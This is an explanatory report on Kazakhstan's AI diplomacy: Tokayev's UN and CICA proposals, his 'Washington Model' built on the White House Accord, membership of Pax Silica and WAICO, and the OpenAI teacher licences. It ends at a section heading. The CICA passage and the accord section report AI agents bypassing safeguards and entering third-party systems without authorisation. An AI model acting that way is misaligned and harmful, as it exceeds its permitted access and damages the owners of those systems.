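# Kazakhstan's AI diplomacy and its bid to lead Central Asia

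## What Tokayev has proposed on AI at the UN and in Astana

Kazakhstan is the largest country in Central Asia and has about 20 million people. It is landlocked, borders Russia to the north and China to the east, and became independent when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. It exports mainly oil, metals and uranium, and most overland freight between Asia and Europe crosses its territory. Because a quarrel with either neighbour would be very risky, its governments have pursued what they call a multi-vector foreign policy, keeping working ties with Russia, China, the West and others without depending on any one of them. Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, president since 2019 and a career diplomat who once headed the UN's office in Geneva, has extended this policy to artificial intelligence. In 2026 Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on technology supply chains, and the World AI Cooperation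 Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, explains that the country needs technology from both superpowers and wants a say in the rules.

Kazakhstan has built its AI institutions at home quickly. Tokayev has chaired a council on AI development since its creation in May 2025, and by October he had added a Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development. Mussaliyev (2025), speaking for Kazakhstan at a UN telecommunications conference that November, reported that the Law on Artificial Intelligence had been signed the day before. The national supercomputer, Alem.cloud, was running by September 2025. Alem.ai, an international AI centre in Astana that houses companies, schools and laboratories, opened on 2 October. Tokayev then declared 2026 the Year of Digitalization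 and Artificial Intelligence. Kazakhstan also has its own large language model, Alem LLM, and one of its first uses was an AI "virtual member" of the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the sovereign wealth fund. Even so, Tokayev's proposals concern rules for a technology that others build. Kazakhstan does not develop frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, which come from a small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese.

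### From the Astana International Forum to Digital Bridge, 2025

The Astana International Forum is a conference that the Kazakh government hosts for foreign leaders and heads of international organisations. It met on 29 and 30 May 2025, and its speakers included the presidents of Rwanda and North Macedonia and the former UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Factsheet on the Astana International Forum* (2025). Tokayev gave AI only a few lines in his address, which Akorda, the president's office, published as *Statement President of the Republic of Kazakhstan Mr. Kassym-Jomart Tokayev*. He said that the rise of AI made wars over history and political grudges look "outdated and even bizarre". He also said that Kazakhstan wanted to become an academic and innovation hub, and that a powerful supercomputer had already arrived in the country. He made no proposal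 on AI rules, but he argued that "Middle Powers", states with some influence but less reach than a superpower, should take on more responsibility in international bodies. His later AI proposals rest on that argument. It is unclear whether the forum met again in 2026; Tokayev's known statements on AI that year came at other venues.

He said more about AI at the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025. The Astana Times' *It is Time for Serious Conversation, Says Tokayev at UN* follows the official account, as the newspaper generally does, and quotes him calling AI a breakthrough that "can be a true engine of human progress". He promised that Kazakhstan would be a fully digital state within three years and said 90 percent of public services were already online. He also welcomed the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new forum for governments, companies and researchers. Usmanova (2025),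 in *Kazakhstan to integrate AI across economy and public services*, adds that he offered Kazakhstan's active participation, with the aim of safety and inclusivity. In the same speech he offered to host informal talks on nuclear disarmament and repeated an older proposal for an international agency on biological safety. The AI offer was thus one of several in which Kazakhstan would provide the venue or institution for addressing a problem that larger powers had failed to settle.

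Nine days later, at a technology forum in Astana, Tokayev recalled that Kazakhstan had voluntarily renounced nuclear weapons more than thirty years before, and said it now spoke "with equal conviction" that AI "must be used only for peaceful purposes" (*Speech by President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev at the Digital Bridge 2025 International Forum*). He ruled out its use in the military sphere, in cyberattacks and in any project that might threaten international stability.

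Kazakhstan's nuclear record gives it standing. The Soviet Union carried out about 450 nuclear tests there and left an arsenal of strategic warheads when it collapsed. Kazakhstan sent the warheads to Russia, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, and accepted international inspection of its nuclear sites, so outsiders could verify its sacrifice. It has made no equivalent sacrifice on AI because it has no frontier models to give up, and its pledge of peaceful use does not restrain the laboratories and armed forces that have them. Warheads can also be counted and shipped away, whereas the same language model can draft a school timetable or help to break into a computer network. Tokayev claimed only equal conviction, not equal sacrifice, but he announced no step to bind Kazakhstan's own army or security services, which it could do without owning a frontier model.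 The nuclear comparison therefore works better as a credential for a host or mediator than as a precedent for AI disarmament.

In the same speech he welcomed China's proposal for a global organisation for AI cooperation, the future WAICO. A year later he praised an American plan.

### The statements of 2026

In December 2025 Tokayev suggested that the Eurasian Economic Union, a customs bloc of Russia, Kazakhstan and three other former Soviet republics, issue a joint statement on the responsible development of AI. The members had adopted the statement, which sets out common approaches, by the bloc's forum on 28 May 2026, according to The Astana Times' *President Tokayev Calls for AI-Driven Integration at Eurasian Economic Forum*.

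The UN Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July 2026. At the opening on 6 July, Secretary-General António Guterres said that it gave "every country a seat at the table" for the first time, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), published by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency. Zhaslan Madiyev, deputy prime minister and minister for AI, represented Kazakhstan. He asked that cooperation be built on inclusivity and interoperability, meaning that one country's rules and systems should work with another's. Both are common themes at such meetings, and both suit a country that buys from several suppliers. On 8 July Madiyev also attended the first meeting of the AI for Good Global Commission, a body under the ITU. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Zhaslan Madiyev Joins the AI for Good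 Global Commission* presents his seat as proof of the country's growing role in the international AI agenda, though the commission's stated tasks are practical, such as promoting trustworthy AI and widening access to technology. Later that month, in Shanghai, Tokayev called for a permanent international expert platform on AI regulation, standards and ethics.

Foreign Minister Mukhtar Tileuberdi, not Tokayev, led the delegation to the General Assembly in September. *Kazakhstan Brings Broader Agenda to UN General Assembly* (Kemelova, 2026) reported at the start of the debate that Tileuberdi was due to deliver the national statement. The Foreign Ministry listed AI among its priorities at the UN, along with nuclear disarmament, peacekeeping, water and volunteering. Tokayev made the more ambitious proposal a week later in Astana.

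On 1 October he spoke at AI & Digital Bridge, the previous year's forum under a new name. Most of the speech dealt with the digital state, start-up support, specialist training and technology cooperation with other countries, but in one passage he warned against too much regulation. Kemelova (2026), in *Tokayev Calls for Responsible AI Development, Stronger Technology Cooperation*, quotes his worry that "promising teams, developments and capital" would leave for other jurisdictions. He wanted rules graded by risk, with requirements that are "strict, but not excessive" (*Tokayev Seeks to Take Trump's AI 'Washington Model' Global*, The Times of Central Asia, 2026) where safety, citizens' rights or vital interests are at stake. He also said that AI should not create "new dividing lines" between countries, a natural concern for a country that buys technology while both superpowers are organising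 their suppliers and customers into groups.

Two weeks later, on 15 October, Tokayev made a stronger case for regulation at the summit of the Conference on Interaction and Confidence-Building Measures in Asia (CICA), a security forum that Kazakhstan initiated in 1992. China, Russia, India and Iran are members, and the United States is an observer. He warned that the development of AI must not outpace humanity's ability to control it. *Жасанды интеллектінің дамуы адамзаттың оны тиімді бақылау қабілетінен асып түспеуі керек* (Альжанов, 2026), a report for the channel Astana TV, gives his reasoning. He said that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had already bypassed safeguards and entered outside systems without permission, and that AI's capabilities were growing while the means of regulating it under international law remained immature. Unless states introduced such legal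 mechanisms, he argued, these incidents would grow more serious and could inflame conflicts between countries. He asked CICA to add AI to the five areas in which its members already take steps to build trust.

The two speeches are in some tension but do not flatly contradict each other, since a government can want light rules for start-ups and strict ones for systems that escape control. The CICA speech is awkward because of a proposal Tokayev made between the two. On 2 October he endorsed a voluntary agreement among American companies, some of which had disclosed the incidents he then cited at CICA as grounds for international law.

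### The White House Accord and the "Washington Model"

President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord's title reflects an order Trump signed the same day, which replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Tokayev adopted the usage at CICA, where he spoke of "artificial or super intelligence".

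*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the companies promised for frontier models. First, each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. This monitoring covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company must also ensure that its models do not hack into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and is responsible for ensuring that the problems are fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly and develop common standards.

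Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* describes the accord as not legally enforceable and quotes Trump's summary: "They're going to police themselves." His phrase "morally binding" therefore does not imply legal force. On the same day he promised never to "stifle" the technology, so he was not offering a binding rule with penalties, and the accord relied on the public word of six named executives. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that he also spoke of a committee of about ten people to watch over the enterprise and promised to name an overseer within days. The signatories left room for later laws.

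Even those involved in the accord had different opinions of it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing, or had already committed to, some of what they promised. They also quote Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who doubted that it was wise to rely so heavily on self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which its models entered third-party systems without authorisation.

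Tokayev discussed the accord three days after the signing, at the third meeting of his AI council. *Tokayev Urges AI-Driven Industrial Transformation, Proposes 'Washington Model' for Global AI Governance* (Bulatkulova, 2026) reports that he welcomed it as a sign that governments and businesses both saw the risks as crossing borders. He said it could serve as a model for other countries after experts had considered it. He named it the "Washington Model" and said it "could become the basis for an international treaty" under UN auspices. He also said Kazakhstan was ready to act as a platform for the talks, and told the council to draft concrete proposals for a Kazakh initiative, to be presented at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

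Tokayev was describing two different outcomes. Interested countries could easily copy the accord by asking their own companies for similar promises, without any negotiation. A UN treaty would be a far larger undertaking. In his published remarks, Tokayev does not specify which the council should draft first or what a treaty would contain.

The choice of model has obvious advantages for Tokayev. The Times of Central Asia observes that the accord suits his preference for light regulation, and that his endorsement fits a pattern in his dealings with Trump, whose "common-sense policies" he had praised in July. Trump had also invited him to Miami, where a proposal named after the host's capital is likely to get a polite hearing. It is less clear that Tokayev chose the accord for its content, since at Digital Bridge a year earlier he had demanded a ban on military uses of AI, and the accord's four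 layers include no such ban.

### What a treaty would require

Turning the accord into a treaty would first require changing the parties from companies to states. Each government would promise to make the developers on its territory maintain the controls, and would answer to other governments if they did not. In the United States, that would normally require the consent of two thirds of the Senate and probably new legislation, and the president has just chosen to do without either. Most other states, including Kazakhstan, have no frontier developer to supervise. To give them real obligations, the drafters would need to add matters that the accord leaves out, such as the large data centres a country hosts for foreign firms or a duty to report incidents on its networks.

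The duties would need far more precise wording. "Robust internal controls" may do for a pledge between a president and six executives, but a state could not tell from those words whether another state had broken them. Negotiators would have to define a frontier model, decide which test results should stop a release, and set the consequences of a breach. They would also have to agree on what the treaty is for. Campaigners against superintelligence wrote *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, as an illustration for major governments. Its purpose is to prevent anyone from building AI that surpasses humans, which they expect would take many separate mechanisms. The signatories of the White House Accord, by contrast, intend to go on building. A treaty based on their text would regulate how companies supervise themselves but would not limit what they make.

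Verification is the widest gap. Under the accord, the company hires the auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's board, and no foreign government sees the findings. A separate arrangement, also voluntary, allows the US government to review frontier models, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that its terms were not public. A treaty would need inspectors whom rivals trust, with access to models that are among the most valuable trade secrets. Kazakhstan's nuclear past is of more practical use here than it was in the Digital Bridge speech, because the country has lived under international inspection. But nuclear inspectors measure a physical material, and there is no agreed equivalent for software that a company can copy in minutes.

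A treaty without China would leave out the main competitor of the American companies and, by Tokayev's own account in Shanghai, the country that produces more than half of the world's AI researchers. No Chinese company signed the accord, and Beijing has just founded its own organisation for AI cooperation. It would probably not accept a text called the "Washington Model", though the label is the easiest part to change. American reluctance may be just as hard to overcome, because making Trump's accord universal would require an agreement with China that he does not currently want. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, which is a modest precedent. Days later Trump explained why he had not wanted to go further, saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." The Star's *Trump rejects calls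 to work with China on AI safety* (2026) appeared on the day Tokayev made his proposal.

### The G20 summit in Miami

The G20 brings together the largest economies, including the United States and China, so it is a sensible place to try out the idea. Its Miami summit is on 14 and 15 December 2026. Kazakhstan is not a member. It has attended twice at the host's invitation, in St Petersburg in 2013 and Hangzhou in 2016 (Kemelova, 2026, *Tokayev Prepares for G20 Summit in Miami Amid Deepening Kazakhstan-US Ties*). A guest can propose an idea and lobby for it, but only members negotiate the summit's declaration.

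Tokayev discussed the preparations on 18 November with Yerzhan Kazykhan, his special representative for negotiations with the United States. The official account of the meeting covered the visit and the wider partnership with Washington but did not mention the AI initiative. As of 6 December, no draft of the initiative was publicly known, and neither Washington nor Beijing was known to have endorsed the idea of a treaty.

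## Kazakhstan in both the American and the Chinese AI groupings, and its ties with Russia and the Gulf

A UN treaty based on the White House Accord would need both Washington and Beijing to agree. Kazakhstan has tried to stay close to both, and it joined the American-led and Chinese-led AI groupings within three weeks in the summer of 2026. Tokayev had set this course a year earlier. In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan and China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. In August Tokayev told officials to study the American plan and "draw practical conclusions". He also said that Kazakhstan should support the Chinese proposal and help prepare it, according to Tengrinews' *No time to relax*. Kazakhstan could then join only the Chinese project, because the American-led grouping, Pax Silica, did not yet exist.

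### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Statement

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. Kertai (2026), in *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, counts seven signatories of its declaration at the launch and 25 by August 2026. The declaration is not legally binding. In the full text, published in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, signatories agree to cooperate on investment screening and against state-subsidised overcapacity. They also agree to protect sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern", and to seek data centres, cables and networks that those countries or entities do not control. The declaration names no country, though China is the obvious one. In return, the signatories "will endeavor" to give trusted partners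 access to the whole range of AI technology, but this does not guarantee that any partner will receive chips.

Madiyev, the minister for AI, signed Kazakhstan's accession to Pax Silica in Washington on 25 June 2026, making it the first Central Asian state to join. On the same occasion he signed the AI Opportunity Statement, a milder text than Pax Silica's, which 35 countries have now signed. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published it under its formal title, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The signatories favour light regulation, joint research on energy and minerals, private investment in data centres and wider access to computing power. They also plan to explore exporting "our AI stack" together, meaning the chips, networks and models that make up a working system. The statement has no passage on countries of concern and does not forbid membership of other groupings.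 Bahrain signed it without joining Pax Silica, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*.

Kazakhstan wants to use Pax Silica to do more than export raw materials. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026) mentions mineral processing, components for batteries and semiconductors, and data centres, but no specific project, investor or sum of money.

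Kazakhstan's current supplies of minerals and nuclear fuel are more substantial. It mined about 40 percent of the world's uranium in 2025 and provided 28 percent of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, second only to Canada, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). The Ulba Metallurgical Plant makes nuclear fuel pellets as well as beryllium, tantalum and niobium products, and the country also produces copper, titanium and other metals needed for electronics and power grids. A gallium plant with a capacity of 15 tonnes a year and a US-supported tungsten mine and refinery are still only planned. Kazakhstan can also offer its location on the Middle Corridor, the freight route from Central Asia across the Caspian Sea to Europe. It was already supplying uranium to the United States before it joined Pax Silica in 2026, so that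 trade does not depend on membership. If membership brings anything new, it will be in processing and computing.

### WAICO and the Shanghai speech

On 16 July Madiyev signed the agreement founding WAICO in Shanghai. The Kazakh ministry had put the draft out for public comment until 15 July and expected no negative social, economic or legal consequences, according to Elgeldina's *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization*. Twenty-nine states signed that day, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, followed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

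WAICO is an intergovernmental organisation with a headquarters in Shanghai, so it has a more formal structure than Pax Silica. Its members are to cooperate on AI for civilian purposes only. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. So far, membership seems to carry few obligations. The Times of Central Asia found no commitments on data sharing, computing access, procurement or controlled technology in Kazakhstan's published summary of the agreement.

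In return, China offers training, shared experience and a voice in setting standards. President Xi Jinping has also promoted Chinese open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves, to countries that cannot afford the leading American systems. However, Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of its best models, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (2026).

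Tokayev spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after the signing. "No country should remain merely a consumer of AI," he said, according to the translation in *Tokayev Offers Astana to Host New Global AI Body’s First Meeting* (Bland, 2026). He called WAICO's creation historic and offered to host its first meeting in Astana. Besides the permanent expert platform, he wanted common standards for testing and certifying AI systems, so Kazakhstan could compare its suppliers' products on the same tests and rely partly on checks made elsewhere.

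His proposals to China itself were more commercial. Akorda's *The Head of State addressed the World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) describes a "Kazakhstan-China Digital Bridge" to speed up digital trade and serve as a model for the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas infrastructure. Tokayev also asked Beijing to help make 2027 a year of joint AI projects. He presented Alatau City, a planned digital city with its own legal regime, as a place for technology companies and investors, "first of all, from China".

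Alatau City could cause more trouble with Washington than anything known about WAICO's obligations. Three weeks earlier Kazakhstan had signed a declaration in favour of data centres free from control by "entities of concern". If a Chinese company built or ran a data centre in Alatau, American officials could cite that declaration. His call for common standards also fits poorly with American policy. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported in June that the Trump administration opposed working with international governing bodies on AI frameworks but was willing to coordinate with allies on some issues.

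### The draft letter from Washington

On 14 August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The undated draft said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", called signing the Pax Silica Declaration "a commitment", and urged governments to "choose deliberately". A US official told Reuters that partners "can't have it both ways", as quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* (2026).

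Qatar may also belong to both groupings, although most reports describe Kazakhstan as the only country that does. Kazakhstan Today's *Kazakhstan Becomes Founding Member of Global AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the Kazakh AI ministry named Qatar among the founders of WAICO. The Kazakh government also lists Qatar as a member of Pax Silica.

Accounts of the draft also differ on how strict it is. Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) opens with a warning that countries would be excluded from the American coalition if they also joined the rival one. bne IntelliNews describes a narrower rule, under which members could not join initiatives whose requirements conflict with those of Pax Silica. Kazakhstan could accept the narrower rule, since it could argue that WAICO's general aims do not conflict with Pax Silica's requirements. The draft reportedly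 does not define a conflict, name China, set a deadline or provide a way to judge violations.

The State Department had still not sent the letter on 9 November, and as of 6 December there were no known reports that it had sent or revised it. Kazakh officials may have heard the message anyway. Paul Kapur, the US assistant secretary of state for the region, reportedly visited Astana in late August and expressed concern that Kazakhstan had joined two "mutually exclusive" initiatives. *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026), by RFE/RL's Russian-language Central Asian service, Azattyq Asia, attributes this to the news site Cronos.Asia and adds that the Kazakh reply is unknown.

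China's embassy in Washington responded by urging the United States to stop "sowing discord" and not to politicise trade and technology. Kazakhstan made no public comment on the draft but kept working with China. On 18 August the two countries' academies of sciences agreed to build an AI platform for research, and they are also developing specialised models for water management under the name DeepBas. Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) takes such projects as a sign that Kazakhstan will not comply. The academies' agreement is weak evidence of that, since it came only four days after the Reuters report and was probably in preparation earlier. Tokayev's interview with the Chinese news agency Xinhua around the end of August is stronger evidence. The American objection was already public when he said that Kazakhstan's approach to fair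 access to technology was in line with China's and praised WAICO again.

Uzbekistan answered more openly, though it had less to lose because it belongs to WAICO but not to Pax Silica. Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to President Shavkat Mirziyoyev, said on 24 August that American companies had the most advanced chips and models, while Chinese open-source models were much cheaper. "And we would like to have access to both," he said.

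### Leverage, or American tolerance?

In *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (The Astana Times, 2026), Allen Alekeyev sees membership in both groupings as a source of influence. He draws on the political economist Susan Strange, who used "structural power" to mean the ability to set the rules and conditions under which other governments and firms must act. The United States and China have that power in AI. Kazakhstan supplies land, energy and raw materials, while the core technology stays abroad. But Strange also argued that weaker states still choose among the options stronger ones give them. Alekeyev thinks Kazakhstan has the most choice where norms and institutions are still forming, and that it uses that freedom to give each power a different role. It offers Washington norms and a place to promote them (his example is the "Washington Model"), and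 it offers Beijing an institutional presence.

The roles overlap more than he suggests. In Shanghai, Tokayev offered norms to Beijing too, including testing standards and an expert platform on ethics. It is also hard to show that belonging to both groupings has benefited Kazakhstan. Alekeyev cites its work with the Chinese developer 01.AI and its OpenAI licences for teachers, but both began before Kazakhstan joined either grouping. They show that Kazakhstan can buy from both sides, but not that it has leverage over them.

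A more pessimistic view is that the arrangement will last only as long as Washington tolerates it. Wilder Alejandro Sánchez, a Washington consultant quoted by Azattyq Asia, thinks Astana miscalculated by not expecting the United States to draw a "red line", though he does not call joining both groupings a mistake. The practical danger is that the United States can restrict exports of AI chips, which need replacing every few years, as bne IntelliNews points out. It cites the precedent of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group that removed equipment made by China's Huawei as it moved closer to the United States.

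American pressure would also have drawbacks for Washington. Kazakhstan's minerals are a main reason for wanting it in Pax Silica, and expelling it would weaken the supply chains the grouping is meant to strengthen. The Kazakh political scientist Zamir Karazhanov told The Times of Central Asia that pressuring the country would fail, and that its position was probably closer to China's for now. Sánchez likewise doubts that Astana would choose Washington over Beijing on certain issues.

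The pessimistic view is more convincing for computing, where Kazakhstan has no substitute for foreign chips, than for minerals, where the Americans need what it sells. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, asked in January about countries such as Kazakhstan that have close relations with China, said that minerals and chip manufacturing raised "different levels of sensitivity". Washington could therefore compromise by letting the minerals trade continue while imposing strict conditions on data centres and advanced technology. That would keep Kazakhstan in both groupings, but mainly as a supplier of raw materials, a role it hopes to outgrow.

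### Russia

Russia is also a founding member of WAICO. Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of staff to President Vladimir Putin, signed for Russia at the same ceremony as Madiyev. WAICO thus includes both of Kazakhstan's large neighbours, China and Russia, neither of which belongs to Pax Silica. According to the Caspian Policy Center (2025), Kazakhstan had already raised its relations with Russia to a "comprehensive strategic partnership and alliance" in November 2025, the same year it announced large commercial deals with the United States.

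There is less to report on AI cooperation between Kazakhstan and Russia. Both are party to the Eurasian Economic Union (EAEU) joint statement on responsible AI, which Tokayev had suggested. According to ANKASAM's *Work on the EAEU Joint Statement on the Responsible Development of AI*, it defines the main areas of cooperation on AI across the members' economies. The statement is political, and any joint projects would need separate agreements.

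On 25 July 2026, nine days after the WAICO signing, Tokayev proposed a pilot digital transport corridor between Kazakhstan and Russia, as Interfax-Kazakhstan (2026) reported. Such corridors generally replace paper freight documents with electronic ones and let officials track cargo across borders. They may use AI, for instance to select lorries for inspection, but do not need it. No agreement to build the corridor is publicly known. On the same day, Tokayev said Russia had become the largest investor in Kazakhstan's economy, which helps explain why he wants trade between the two countries to move faster.

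Russia probably matters more to Kazakhstan's AI plans as a security concern for American suppliers than as a supplier. Western sanctions restrict Russia's access to advanced chips, and it shares a customs union and a very long land border with Kazakhstan. So US officials who approve chip exports to Kazakhstan will want to know that the chips stay there. Kazakhstan has tightened its law on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and now tracks their movement electronically. The Times of Central Asia considers this record relevant to whether Kazakhstan can enforce restrictions around sensitive projects.

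Little is documented about direct AI agreements between the two countries. No agreement on the scale of Pax Silica or WAICO is known, but there may well be smaller ones between ministries, universities or companies.

### The Gulf

The United Arab Emirates joined Pax Silica in January 2026 and brought G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 to the Washington summit in June, according to the UAE Embassy. Qatar is also a member, but Saudi Arabia was not on the member list the Kazakh government published that month. Oman is a founder of WAICO, TV BRICS reported. The Gulf states are therefore split between the two groupings, and Kazakhstan can work with most of them without offending either superpower.

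Kazakhstan's best-known AI partner in the Gulf is Presight, an Abu Dhabi data-analytics company that belongs to G42. Presight is often described as Kazakhstan's partner in building the Alem.cloud supercomputer, but it is unclear how much of the system it designed or supplied, whether it put in any money, and whether it still helps run the machine. This matters for Kazakhstan's independence because a contractor that only installed the equipment has far less influence than one that maintains it or controls access.

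Kazakhstan would still depend on American decisions even if Presight played a large role. The UAE needs American approval for the most advanced chips, and G42 gave up Huawei equipment as it aligned with Washington. Emirati companies can bring money and engineers, and they may be easier partners politically than American or Chinese ones, but they cannot supply the best hardware independently of the United States.

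No specific AI agreement between Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan is confirmed, but the evidence is too limited to tell whether one exists.

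## Agreements with OpenAI, Telegram and other foreign AI firms

Membership of Pax Silica and WAICO has so far given Kazakhstan little that ordinary people can use. Its agreements with foreign companies have provided more, especially the one with OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT. On 6 November 2025, during Tokayev's visit to Washington, OpenAI signed a memorandum with the AI ministry, the Ministry of Science and Higher Education, the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom and a financial group, Freedom Holding Corp. The memorandum provides for at least 165,000 ChatGPT Edu licences a year for three years, according to gov.kz's *Kazakhstan and OpenAI sign Memorandum of understanding to advance ai-powered education*. ChatGPT Edu is a version for educational institutions with administrative controls and added data protection. "A year" probably means the same 165,000 people keep their access for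 three years, since later official accounts give 165,000 as the total.

### OpenAI and the 165,000 licences

Freedom, a Nasdaq-listed brokerage and banking group run by Timur Turlov, pays for the licences. Kazakhstan is its main market. According to its announcement, PR Newswire's *OpenAI and Freedom Holding Corp. to Advance Digital Education In Kazakhstan* (2025), Freedom finances the project, OpenAI supplies the service with support in Kazakh and Russian, and the government coordinates the work of ministries and schools. The announcement does not include the cost.

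After the memorandum, OpenAI signed the main agreement with Freedom and Bilim Group, a Kazakh education technology company that integrates ChatGPT Edu into the school system, according to Astana Hub, the state-backed technology park. Astana Hub also says the project uses no budget money or outside grants. No ministry signed the main agreement, so the government may have little contractual control over a service that its teachers rely on.

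Freedom also has a business interest in the project. Teachers reach ChatGPT Edu through Bilim Group's platform, BilimClass, and Freedom has since bought a stake in Bilim Group, according to fbroker.kz's *Freedom Holding Corp. acquires a stake in Bilim Group*. Freedom now gains when teachers spend more time on the platform, though that does not make its gift improper. OpenAI gains a national customer and a test of its product across a whole education system.

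Teachers in preschools, schools and vocational colleges get 100,000 of the licences, university staff get 62,800, and members of the Astana Hub network get 2,200. Turlov promised in February 2026 that "each teacher will receive a smart assistant" for lesson plans and tests (*Timur Turlov explained how OpenAI licenses will be distributed for Kazakhstan* (2026)). But Kazakhstan has several hundred thousand teachers, so 100,000 licences cannot cover them all.

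In January 2026, Kazakhstan joined the first cohort of OpenAI's Education for Countries programme, with Estonia, Greece, Jordan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, the United Arab Emirates and Italy's conference of university rectors. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Joins OpenAI’s Education for Countries Initiative* (2026) describes this as the start of the nationwide rollout. Training with OpenAI specialists was due to begin the same month.

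### How much teachers use it

OpenAI (2026) reports in *The next phase of OpenAI's Education for Countries* that more than 84,000 Kazakh educators had completed AI-readiness training by May. That is about half the number of licences, but it shows only that people finished a course. The usage data is more useful. In the first month, 44,000 active educators, just over a quarter of the planned licence holders, sent 1.5 million prompts. That is about 34 each, or roughly one a day. OpenAI does not define "active", so the count may include people who tried the service only once. However, the rollout was phased, so many teachers had probably not started yet. This is a respectable beginning, but the data does not show how many educators kept using the service.

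Newer figures are hard to find. In a Newsweek opinion article, *Kazakhstan’s deputy PM*, Madiyev (2026) was still citing the May training total on 5 December. Officials have reported more on distribution. In June the science ministry said that institutions, teachers, students and researchers had all 165,000 licences, according to Forbes.kz's *OpenAI запустила в Казахстане масштабный проект* (2026). But gov.kz's *Kazakhstan entered the TOP 30 countries*, the government's account of the same OpenAI visit, says educators were still "being granted access". In western Kazakhstan's Atyrau Region, about 5,000 educators had received licences by August, according to Ак Жайык's *От ChatGPT до новых школ*. In November Tokayev said that university teachers had access too (Гринько, 2026, *Токаев рассказал о партнерстве Казахстана с OpenAI*). The licences have clearly reached institutions around the country,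 but lecturers may not be using the ones their universities hold.

The effect on teaching is even harder to judge. Nine in ten of the Kazakh educators OpenAI surveyed called ChatGPT Edu useful for work, but the company does not say how many it surveyed or how it chose them. In Estonia, OpenAI is working with the University of Tartu and Stanford to study how AI affects the learning of more than 20,000 students, and has promised to publish the findings. Valerie Focke, who leads OpenAI's education work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said the Kazakh rollout would also be accompanied by research. In The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Moves Early on AI in Education Through OpenAI Partnership*, she was already confident of "net positive learning outcomes", though no results from Kazakh classrooms are publicly known to support that.

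Many teachers would probably use AI even without the agreement. In a survey of 7,223 teachers from all 20 regions, 47.9 percent used some AI tool to plan lessons. The education department in Almaty, the largest city, counts more than 200,000 users in its school system of AI platforms such as Google's Gemini and NotebookLM and the design tool Canva, according to Тихонова (2026), in *Не подсказка, а инструмент*. A fair evaluation would therefore compare teachers who have the licence with teachers who use free tools, not with teachers who use no AI.

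In the same survey, Каринова (2026), *Учителя готовы к переменам*, reports that 61.5 percent of the teachers feared pupils would become less independent and 58 percent feared that critical thinking would weaken. Almost half found it hard to tell whether a pupil had used AI. Karinova is a secretary of the ruling Amanat party and presents the results as support for state policy, which makes the unwelcome numbers more believable. The current ChatGPT Edu licences go mainly to staff, so they do not directly give schoolchildren access. But Tokayev signed a decree in May 2026 on bringing AI into secondary education, and teachers will face these problems whichever product the schools choose.

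### Language, data and the end of the sponsorship

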